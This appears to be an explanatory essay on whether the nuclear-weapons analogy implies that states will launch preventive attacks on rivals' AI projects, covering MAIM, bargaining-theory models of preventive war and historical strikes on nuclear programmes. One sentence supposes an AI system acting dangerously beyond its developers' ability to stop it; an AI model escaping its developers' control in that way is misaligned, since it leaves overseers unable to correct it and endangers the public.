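# Nuclear Weapons as an Analogy for Transformative AI: Delayed Harm, Hidden Progress and the Case for Striking First

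## The argument and the terms it uses

The nuclear analogy in AI strategy compares nuclear weapons with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change economies and the balance of power on the scale of an industrial revolution. One strand concerns war. States have attacked, or considered attacking, a rival's nuclear programme before it had produced a weapon, because the finished weapon would threaten them later and they could not tell how near it was. Some strategists argue that advanced AI has the same two features, delayed harm and hidden progress, and will invite the same response.

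The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They propose that states deter such attempts by threatening to sabotage them, a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

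The idea has since moved into ordinary policy work. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which urges the US government to rehearse when and how it "might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build human-level AI. Wilkins (2026) covered it for the news site Futurism under a headline that began *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. "Intervene" is broader than "strike", since it could also cover computer sabotage or cutting the supply of chips. Similar differences in wording occur throughout the debate, so the terms need some care.

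### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack forestalls an enemy strike that the attacker believes to be imminent. A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that would mature later, such as a weapon still under construction. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. The pre-emptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Its model case of pre-emption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which began the Six-Day War. Its example of prevention is Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq. Israel attacked because of what the reactor might later make possible, although no Iraqi strike was imminent.

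RAND treats pre-emptive and preventive attacks as ends of a continuum and calls the whole range "anticipatory attack", since both are offensive acts with a defensive purpose. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one. Calling a preventive attack pre-emptive therefore gives it a better legal standing. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 did this by using "preemptive" for strikes on states that were still developing weapons of mass destruction.

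Writers on AI also often call preventive attacks preemptive. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, says that states would "preemptively sabotage" threatening AI projects and likens this to American action against Iran's nuclear development. Both targets are unfinished programmes, so both attacks are preventive in RAND's sense. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) likewise refers to "preemptive strikes" on a state that is still racing towards superintelligence. A critic of MAIM, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, calls the same kind of act preventive, objecting to "threats of preventive war".

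The looser usage has some merit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to its existence, and if the last stretch of development took only weeks, there would be little difference between a later threat and an imminent one. That would move the case toward pre-emption on RAND's continuum, but it would not by itself show that the rival had decided to attack anyone, which is what a pre-emptive attacker believes.

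### Deterrence, second strikes and mutual assured destruction

Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from an action by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The adversary remains able to act, whereas a preventive attack tries to take that ability away. Because deterrence depends on the adversary's judgement, strength alone is not enough. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, given in San Francisco in September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued that American retaliatory power had to be both actual and credible. A potential aggressor, he said, had to believe that the weapons could do what Washington said and that Washington would use them.

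Second-strike capability means having nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. First-strike capability usually means the ability to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces, not just to shoot first. McNamara's figures show how much the United States could lose and still retaliate. It had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, most of which were hidden at sea at any time, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and McNamara estimated that 400 of those, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. A surprise attack could therefore have destroyed four-fifths of the alert weapons and left enough for that retaliation, provided the rest reached their targets.

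Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. A nuclear attack then means, in McNamara's words, "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor". Under MAD, a defensive weapon can fail to make anyone safer. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara advised against one form of missile defence. He argued that the Soviet Union would have to respond by enlarging its offensive force, so the defence would not further reduce the risk of an attack or meaningfully reduce the damage from one.

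MAD describes two states that already have large arsenals. The raid on Osirak belongs to an earlier stage, when one state tries to stop another from getting its first bomb. The AI literature borrows from both stages, sometimes in the same paragraph. MAIM is named after MAD, but the threatened sabotage would target unfinished projects.

### What a rival would be attacking

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is close to the definition in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to perform most cognitive tasks at the level of the most competent humans. The difference matters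 to anyone who wants to set a limit on a rival's progress, because a system could meet one definition but not the other. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers believe AGI has already arrived.

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. Of the routes to superintelligence, advocates of MAIM worry most about an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

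The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build an AI system in stages. They first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a model then works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The processing power of these chips is called compute. In post-training, developers use further examples, rewards and penalties to fit the model to particular uses. Finally, they combine it with other software into a product. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

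A training run produces the model weights, a set of numbers that record the strengths of those connections. The weights are stored in a computer file, which anyone who has it can copy. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private and sell access. An attack on a data centre can wreck chips and halt a run, but it cannot remove copies of the weights already stored elsewhere. Using a copy still requires compute, though much less than the original training did.

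A training run is also a less definite event than a bomb test, because a model can become considerably more capable after the large, conspicuous initial stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving a model more compute while it works on a problem.

### Five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument from the nuclear comparison runs as follows.

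1. A rival's finished capability would do intolerable harm.
2. The harm comes later, so action now can prevent it.
3. Progress is hidden, so waiting for certainty is dangerous.
4. An attack would work.
5. The cost of the attack is lower than the harm.

Therefore, rivals have reason to strike early.

The argument depends on the word "intolerable", because states put up with rivals that have better aircraft or richer economies. Hendrycks and Khoja call many military asymmetries "costly but bearable", but they fear that superintelligence could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, define this as a state's ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They call its worst use, undermining another country's survival,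 "trampling". Harm could also come without a hostile rival, if an AI system acted dangerously and its developers could not stop it.

Prevention is possible only because the harm is delayed. Once a weapon is ready for use, a state can deter, defend or bargain, but it is too late to stop the weapon from being built. Hidden progress adds pressure to strike early. A government that could follow a rival's programme week by week could wait, since the programme might stall or the rival might agree to limits, and an attack would remain possible until the last safe moment. If the government cannot tell when that moment will come, it has to choose between acting too early and acting too late. CNAS raises this possibility for AGI, whose emergence might be "neither discrete nor observable".

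The remaining two premises turn a fear into a plan. A crude sum shows how they combine with the rest. Let H be the harm, p the chance that it arrives if nobody attacks, q the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the full cost of attacking, retaliation included. An attack is then worth its cost only if

p × q × H > C.

If any one of the three factors on the left is close to zero, the case for attack normally fails, however large the other two are. The exception is a harm so large that even a small chance of averting it outweighs the terrible consequences of attacking, and much of the alarm about superintelligence depends on an H of that size. The calculation leaves out the option to wait and reassess next year. Hidden progress affects that option because it makes waiting riskier without making the harm any larger.

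Each premise can fail independently of the others. Patell and Guest list three claims that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to acquire one, and that it would use one to trample others. A government might accept some of these and doubt others. It might also accept that a rival's AI would be intolerable but find no usable attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks might not work, and that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which bears directly on C.

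Two of the premises are also in tension. The better a state hides its programme, the more dangerous it is for a rival to wait, but the harder it may be for that rival to find the right target at the right time. Anyone who argues that secrecy forces states to act early also needs to explain how those states would know what to hit.

The comparison with nuclear weapons may likewise hold for delay but fail on whether destruction would last. A reactor under construction and a large training run both take time and occupy buildings, so AI may resemble the nuclear case in giving an attacker a period in which to act. But a trained model can be copied as a file, while a stock of plutonium cannot, so the destruction of an AI project may be less lasting.

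If the argument is meant as advice to a government, its premises must be true, but if it is meant as a forecast of what governments will do, leaders need only believe them. Leaders may believe a false premise or reject a true one. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that a decisive advantage through AI is possible, yet they warn that the perception of such a threat could be enough to bring on preventive action. Rendall and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which policymakers with no experience of superintelligence dismiss it as science fiction and do nothing, whatever the real danger.

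## Why a delayed and hidden threat can lead to attack

A government that fears a rival's future strength can attack, bargain or do nothing. War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting would, and the rising state has a strong reason to offer one while it is still weak. Theorists of preventive war try to explain why two rational governments that would rather avoid war may still be unable to reach such a settlement.

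### A promise that the rising state cannot make

Most later work builds on *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). In its model, two states dispute how to divide something worth 1. If the first would win a war with probability p, and the two would lose a and b respectively from fighting, whoever wins, then the first state prefers any share above p − a to war, and the second prefers to concede any share below p + b. Because fighting leaves them worse off, both always prefer some range of divisions to war. With even odds and losses of 0.1 each from fighting, both prefer any split between 40:60 and 60:40. An explanation of war must therefore show what kept the states from settling within that range. Fearon finds two convincing obstacles. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a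 deal.

Preventive war is a case of the second obstacle. Fearon isolates it with a model in which each state acts as a single decision-maker and knows the other's strength and motives. In every period, the rising state demands a division, and the other state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war gets its way in all later periods. The rising state's chance of victory increases once, after the first period, and then stays constant. No higher authority can enforce a contract between the two states.

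The result comes from reasoning backwards. In the second period the rising state, now stronger, will demand as much as the other would rather concede than fight over. It might like to promise in advance to ask for less, but once it is strong nothing holds it to that promise. This is the commitment problem. All it can do in the first period is offer generous terms for that period, and the most it can offer is the whole prize, once. If the declining state expects to lose more than that over all the later periods, it attacks. Write p₁ and p₂ for the rising state's chance of winning before and after the shift, δ for the value of the next period relative to this one, and c for the declining state's total cost of war. Attack is then rational when

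δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In Fearon's model, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, where Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Fearon doubts that this logic produced the war by itself, but thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one. The mistrust does not depend on doubts about the rival's character, since both states in the model understand each other perfectly. The weaker party's good intentions do not help, so a bare pledge of restraint carries little weight in this theory. By the same reasoning, a state could decide to attack the leader in AI without thinking it malevolent.

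In the model, the rising state's one way to avoid attack is to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength. European diplomats once called a version of this "compensation". A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) turned this into a more general rule. The bargaining surplus is the value that peace saves, which equals everything there is to divide minus the total of what each state could secure for itself by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than this surplus, because the state that is weak today then cannot credibly promise enough. The rule holds whichever side makes the offers.

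Powell also treats the cost of war differently. Fearon's cost is a fixed sum, which becomes trivial beside a prize that recurs for ever, so very patient states fight over very small shifts. Powell instead lets war destroy a fraction d of everything at stake. For very patient states, war then follows if

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the change in the chance of victory. If war would destroy a tenth of what the states are contesting, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a third, the shift has to exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

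Speed matters because the rule compares the surplus with the shift in a single period. A large change spread over many periods can pass peacefully, because the states can adjust their bargain a little each time. Powell shows this with disputes over land that gives military strength to whoever holds it. The states keep bargaining as long as each concession only slightly changes their odds of winning a war. War becomes possible when one more concession would change those odds sharply, as at a mountain pass or a river.

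Pre-emptive attack works in the same way. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

### An illustration with a known and an unknown date

The numbers in this illustration are invented. State A is strong now and state B is rising. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and both states value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. Scores are averages per period, so a state that held the whole prize forever would score 1. If A goes to war now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning, and fighting would reduce its score by 0.1, so its expected score is 0.5. After B's power has grown, A can count on only 0.1. As in Fearon's model, B sets the terms in each period and leaves A no more than A could get by fighting.

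Suppose first that A knows when the shift will come. In the last period before it, B can offer the whole prize, but that one period has only a tenth of the total weight. A would get

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19,

which is far below the 0.5 from war, so A attacks. In every earlier period A can wait, provided B concedes at least 0.5 each time, since the option of war will be just as good next period.

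Now suppose that A does not know the date, and that in each period the shift may come unseen with chance h. Even if B concedes everything this period, waiting gives A

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − h) × 0.5 + h × 0.1] = 0.55 − 0.36h.

This falls below 0.5 once h exceeds about 0.14, and A then attacks immediately. At h = 0.15, the shift would take almost seven periods to arrive on average. A gives up most of that delay because it cannot tell which period will be the last safe one.

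A may also be unsure whether B has a project at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one exists, and that h is 0.3 if it does. The combined risk is 0.15 per period, so waiting is worth 0.496 and A still attacks, despite knowing there is a 50% chance that B has no project.

In that last case, A only narrowly prefers to attack, and only because B cannot commit to future terms. A quiet period would be evidence that B has no project, lowering A's suspicion from 50% to about 41% and the combined risk to about 12%, which is below the threshold. If B could promise today to hand over the whole prize next period as well, waiting would be slightly better for A than attacking. But B sets new terms each period and will offer only enough to avoid a war, so A gains nothing from learning that the risk is lower.

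A threatened state can therefore wait when the harm is only delayed, but waiting can become irrational when its rival's progress is also hidden. A has to estimate both h and its own later payoff, so an exaggerated report of B's speed can be enough to make A attack.

### When the rival can choose whether to arm

So far B's power has simply grown, as an economy does. But most large, rapid shifts in power happen because a state decides to invest in arms, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) builds its model around that decision. One state chooses whether to arm and the other chooses whether to strike. In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake identified the model's key innovation as the lag between investing in arms and improving the odds of victory, which opens a window for preventive war. Arming is worthwhile only if the later gain covers its cost,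 a condition that Debs and Monteiro state formally in their proofs.

When a state would benefit from arming, the outcome depends on whether its adversary can see it doing so. If arming is perfectly visible, there is peace, because the state would be attacked before it could benefit. It therefore does not arm, and its adversary has no reason to attack. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Mutual restraint is hard to sustain, because if the adversary never attacked without proof, the state could safely arm in secret.

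The illustration gives a rough idea of how good detection has to be. Suppose that B is deciding whether to start a project, and that war would cost B 0.1 as well. Without a project, B keeps 0.5. If A discovers a project in time and attacks, B gets 0.3 (a 0.4 chance of winning minus the cost of war). If the project succeeds unseen, B gets 0.9. B does better by starting only if A's chance of discovering the project in time is below two-thirds. Above that level, the threat of attack deters B, and A never has to carry it out. Including the cost of the project, which is left out here, would lower the threshold a little.

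A threat of this kind can deter a government from deciding to seek a strategic advantage, but it cannot deter economic growth. This makes it hard to apply to AI, because companies build much of the relevant capability to sell it, and a government may gain an advantage without ever deciding to seek one.

Openness can also make disaster more likely in some races. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that compete to build a dangerous technology and can cut corners on safety to get there first. The risk of disaster is usually lower when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, since they may find that they are far apart and compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a small lead almost guarantees victory and states that discover they are level drop their precautions.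 The danger in this model is an accident, so it does not contradict Debs and Monteiro, but a policy that made attack less likely could still make an accident more likely.

### Watching a programme and guessing its stage

Most real programmes are partly visible, so a rival may know that one exists but have only a vague idea of how far it has come. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this situation. In the model, the observing state watches the programme and holds off attacking until the bomb seems imminent.

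The programme has two stages. In each period, a first-stage programme may advance to the second stage, and a second-stage programme may produce a bomb. The observer sometimes, perhaps rarely, receives a signal that reveals the stage. Bas and Coe prove that, without a deal, the proliferating state invests whenever it can, even though discovery at the second stage would bring an attack. A signal that the programme is still at the first stage resets the observer's estimate of the chance that it is at the second stage to zero. The estimate then rises with each period that passes without a signal, and after enough of these periods the observer may attack without any new evidence.

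Bas and Coe assume that everyone would learn of a finished bomb immediately, so each period without one is evidence that the programme is still at an early stage. For illustration, let an early programme have a 10% chance per period of advancing and an advanced one a 20% chance of finishing. The observer then puts the chance that the programme is advanced at 8% after one period without a bomb, 26% after five and 36% after ten, and the estimate never exceeds 44%. If programmes are at least as likely to advance as to finish, this evidence is too weak to stop the estimate climbing towards certainty.

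In this model, the outcome depends a good deal on luck. The same programme may end in a surprise bomb, a crisis or a mistaken war, depending on when it makes progress and when the observer finds out. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits the model, and that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most encounters between a proliferating state and a potential attacker. Emery-Xu and colleagues put this more simply, saying that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of a programme.

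Bas and Coe also warn that delaying nuclear programmes or monitoring them better may encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that an observer who expects to recognise the last stage of a programme can tolerate the earlier ones, which makes starting one safer. Their warning is in tension with the hope that detection deters proliferation.

### Attacking weapons that may not exist

Slightly better intelligence and very good intelligence have different effects, which partly explains why a delayed and hidden threat can lead to attack. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a state that may secretly build a bomb and an enemy whose intelligence is right with a known probability. The first state can prove its innocence by opening its facilities. Some governments would lose little by doing this. Others would rather be attacked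 than lose face at home or look weak to their neighbours, as was arguably true of Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The enemy cannot tell which kind of government it faces. It would most like there to be no bomb and no attack, but it would rather attack by mistake than leave a real bomb alone.

In the paper's numerical example, nine in ten governments never open their facilities, and the enemy's intelligence is right 80% of the time. The enemy attacks 73% of the time overall, and 37.5% of the time when the government has no bomb and the intelligence correctly indicates this.

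The reason is that the target adapts to the enemy's rule. If a report of "no bomb" guaranteed safety, a government could build one and rely on the one-in-five chance that the intelligence would miss it. So many governments do build that even after a reassuring report the enemy puts the chance of a bomb at 53%. By attacking some of the time anyway, it makes building less attractive. Applying the formulas of Jelnov and colleagues to other levels of accuracy, with the rest of the example unchanged, gives these results for governments that refuse inspection:

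| Accuracy of intelligence | Chance that the government has built a bomb | Chance that the enemy attacks | Chance of attack after a "no bomb" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligence | 53% | 89% | no reports |
| 80% | 82% | 81% | 37.5% |
| 95% | 6% | 9% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bomb is more likely with fairly good intelligence than with none, because the enemy hesitates to attack after a "no bomb" report and a bomb that the intelligence misses has a better chance of surviving. The pattern reverses abruptly at about 86% accuracy. Beyond that point, a builder expects to be caught, so few governments build, and the enemy never attacks after a "no bomb" report. With perfect intelligence there are no bombs and no attacks, the same result Debs and Monteiro reach for visible investment.

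Both sides do at least as well when intelligence improves. Jelnov and colleagues point out that a suspected state could therefore gain by leaking information about itself to its enemy. However, they assume that the enemy knows exactly how reliable its intelligence is and that the suspected state cannot feed it false signals, and governments can't be sure of either.

### Testing the assumptions

Studies that apply the theory to AI have reached different conclusions. Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This is consistent with the theory, because a monopolist whose rival is catching up is also a declining state. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead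 to war* argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence, and attributes most of that risk to the commitment problem. The reliability of such forecasts depends on assumptions chosen for convenience in the models.

A basic assumption is that the states are dividing something. Emery-Xu and colleagues object that a race for a powerful technology may have one winner and an enormous reward, so it makes little sense to think of the states as dividing it. Powell answers the general form of this objection by arguing that even when states fight over something they cannot divide, both would prefer some agreements to war. But neither state can trust the other to keep such an agreement.

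The models also treat each state as a single actor. Powell relaxes this assumption and finds that leaders may choose war when their country as a whole would be better off with a settlement. For example, a state might have a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the stakes. Its ruling faction has to give a fifth of the state's resources to domestic opponents, and in peacetime has an even chance of staying in office. By Powell's formula, if victory would raise the faction's chance of staying in office by more than about 15 percentage points, no settlement will satisfy both the faction and the foreign state. This can happen without any shift in power between the two countries. Domestic politics can also discourage war, if leaders expect voters or generals to punish a failed attack.

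The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the cost of war. In the illustration, a moderate increase in this cost does little to restrain A. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the threshold for h only from 14% to 17%, because A would bear the higher cost in a later war too. A cost of 0.4 raises the threshold to 44%, and at 0.5 A does not attack at any level of hidden risk. So a government that can only place the cost between 0.2 and 0.5 cannot tell from the theory whether to attack. Its rival also has strong reason to exaggerate the damage it could do in return.

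The assumption that most favours attack is that it ends the threat permanently. In Fearon's model, the winner gets its way for ever, and Jelnov and colleagues assume that a strike destroys the weapons. Many attacks would only delay the threat. Suppose A's payoff of 0.5 lasts ten periods, after which B has rebuilt and A's payoff falls back to 0.1 for good. The hidden risk needed to justify an immediate attack then roughly doubles, from 14% to 27% per period. If the payoff of 0.5 lasts only five periods, the risk needed is 50%.

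## When states attacked nuclear programmes and when they held back

If the theory is right, states should have been most likely to attack when they thought a rival's finished weapon would be intolerable and could not easily tell when it would be completed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Most happened during wars already under way. From 1942 the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was taking its stock to Germany. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Such raids reveal little about preventive attack, because the attacker did not have to start a war to carry them out. Strikes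 outside a war and attacks that governments planned but then dropped are more informative.

### The Soviet programme, 1945–49

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was the obvious candidate to become the second. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the first bombs, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the capacity of any that tried. President Truman's government instead proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

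Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher who later became the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept an international authority over atomic weapons and be ready to fight if it refused. In a talk at Westminster School in November 1948 he said that unless Soviet policy changed, there would be war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. Newspapers reported this as a call for war. Russell replied that he had urged readiness to use force, not immediate war. In the 1950s he denied ever having favoured preventive war, but in a BBC interview in 1959 he admitted that he had. He said he had expected Moscow to give way, but accepted that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to have the bluff called.

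The philosopher Ray Perkins later argued that in this episode Russell had supported only a conditional threat, which Russell expected to work. Another philosopher, Douglas Lackey, disputed this defence and did not think the condition excused him. Both readings fit what Russell said in 1959. He hoped for a settlement and did not propose a surprise attack, but if he meant the threat, a Soviet refusal would have led to a preventive war.

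The United States was badly placed to carry out such a threat. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, it did not know where the main Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have moved into Western Europe in response. Officials also thought they had time. The historian Vince Houghton collects their predictions in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, Groves expected it to take 20 years, and Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

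Uncertainty about Soviet progress created little urgency, because the people who were uncertain expected a Soviet bomb to come late. The loudest talk of attack came after the Soviets had the bomb. In 1950 the outbreak of the Korean War and then China's entry into it surprised American intelligence, and General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, thought a Soviet attack might be eight months away. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, he and others discussed striking first with nuclear weapons, which would have been pre-emption or something close to it. Truman had publicly rejected preventive war that September, and the United States enlarged its forces instead.

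### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously. Fuhrmann lists tactical nuclear strikes on Chinese facilities and sabotage by agents from Taiwan among his options. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified records. They write that in July 1963 Kennedy asked his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop the Chinese programme or at least accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

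A 1964 State Department study questioned the premise that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. According to the study, China would be far weaker than the United States and could not use the weapon without inviting its own destruction, so there was no case for an attack that would do serious political damage and carry high military risks. In September 1964, President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first device on 16 October.

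The timing of China's test surprised Washington, although American satellites had photographed the test site. In late August 1964, American intelligence analysts estimated that the site would be ready in about two months, but they thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely because China did not seem to have enough plutonium. They misjudged the programme's stage because they were tracking plutonium, while the device used enriched uranium.

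The worst fears of 1963 did not come true. China did not use its weapons, and an American president visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. The fears may still have been reasonable at the time, but the outcome weakens any argument that treats a rival's alarm as a measure of the danger.

### Osirak, 1981

Israel feared an Iraqi bomb because Iraq had fought it in 1948 and 1973. After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and that Israel would have been lost. Israel knew about the reactor but could not verify what Iraq intended to do with it. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and it was under safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities.

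Israel had approached Iran about joint strikes on Iraqi facilities as early as 1977. Iranian jets hit Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and did minor damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli leaders felt they had to strike before it started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

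The raid on the Osirak reactor is the standard example of a successful preventive attack, since Iraq lost the centrepiece of its programme and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the raid delayed Iraq little, because the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material, particularly with French technicians and international inspectors on site. He added that the attack may have strengthened Saddam's commitment to getting a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb without a dedicated weapons programme, and that the attack prompted the regime to start one in secret. The attack also forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, the secret programme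 had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later.

So the raid may have made a bomb technically slower to build while making Iraq more determined to build one. Whether it slowed Iraq overall depends on what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can observe. Braut-Hegghammer's account is more persuasive because it includes the delay that defenders of the raid emphasise and still explains why Iraq was so close to a bomb by 1991. The new programme was also much harder to see. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers heavily damaged some Iraqi plants, but others escaped, partly because the United States did not know that they existed or where they were. UN inspectors uncovered most of the programme only because a defeated Iraq had to give them access.

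### North Korea, 1994

The crisis began when the IAEA found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants and sought special inspections. In response, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. US Secretary of Defense William Perry later said that his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. South Korea had considered raiding the main complex at Yongbyon as early as 1991.

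The Pentagon knew where North Korea's reactor was and believed it could destroy it. It did not know where North Korea kept any plutonium it might already have separated, perhaps enough for one or two bombs. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and commanders expected hundreds of thousands of military casualties in the first months of a war. In October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed after 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, 12 years after the crisis, with no war in between.

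### Iraq, 2003

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq could have a weapon between 2007 and 2009 if it had to make its own nuclear material, or within a year if it obtained the material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and on 7 March 2003 the agency's director told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

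Fear of hidden progress contributed more to the attack on Iraq than to any other attack among these cases, although Iraq was making no nuclear progress at the time. Analysts had missed most of the Iraqi programme before the Gulf War, so in 2002 many took the lack of evidence as a sign of better concealment. Saddam had also obstructed inspectors for years, much as in the model by Jelnov and colleagues.

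### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel learned that Syria, with North Korean help, was close to finishing a reactor at al Kibar in its eastern desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the Air Force could have destroyed the target, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would bring "severe blowback". He declined, and Israel bombed the site itself that September.

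Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid. No evidence of a replacement has emerged, so al Kibar is the strongest example in favour of preventive attack. But the conditions were unusually good. The programme depended on a single building that was not yet operating, and Syria preferred to pretend that the building had never existed. The United States had a much stronger air force than Israel but chose diplomacy, and the two governments differed mainly in how much they had to fear from a Syrian bomb.

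### Iran, from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

The campaign against Iran's programme began with sabotage. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had changed the spin speed of the centrifuges that enrich uranium at the Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Press reports traced the worm to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced about 1,000 damaged centrifuges and kept increasing its output. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later began to enrich well beyond the agreed limits.

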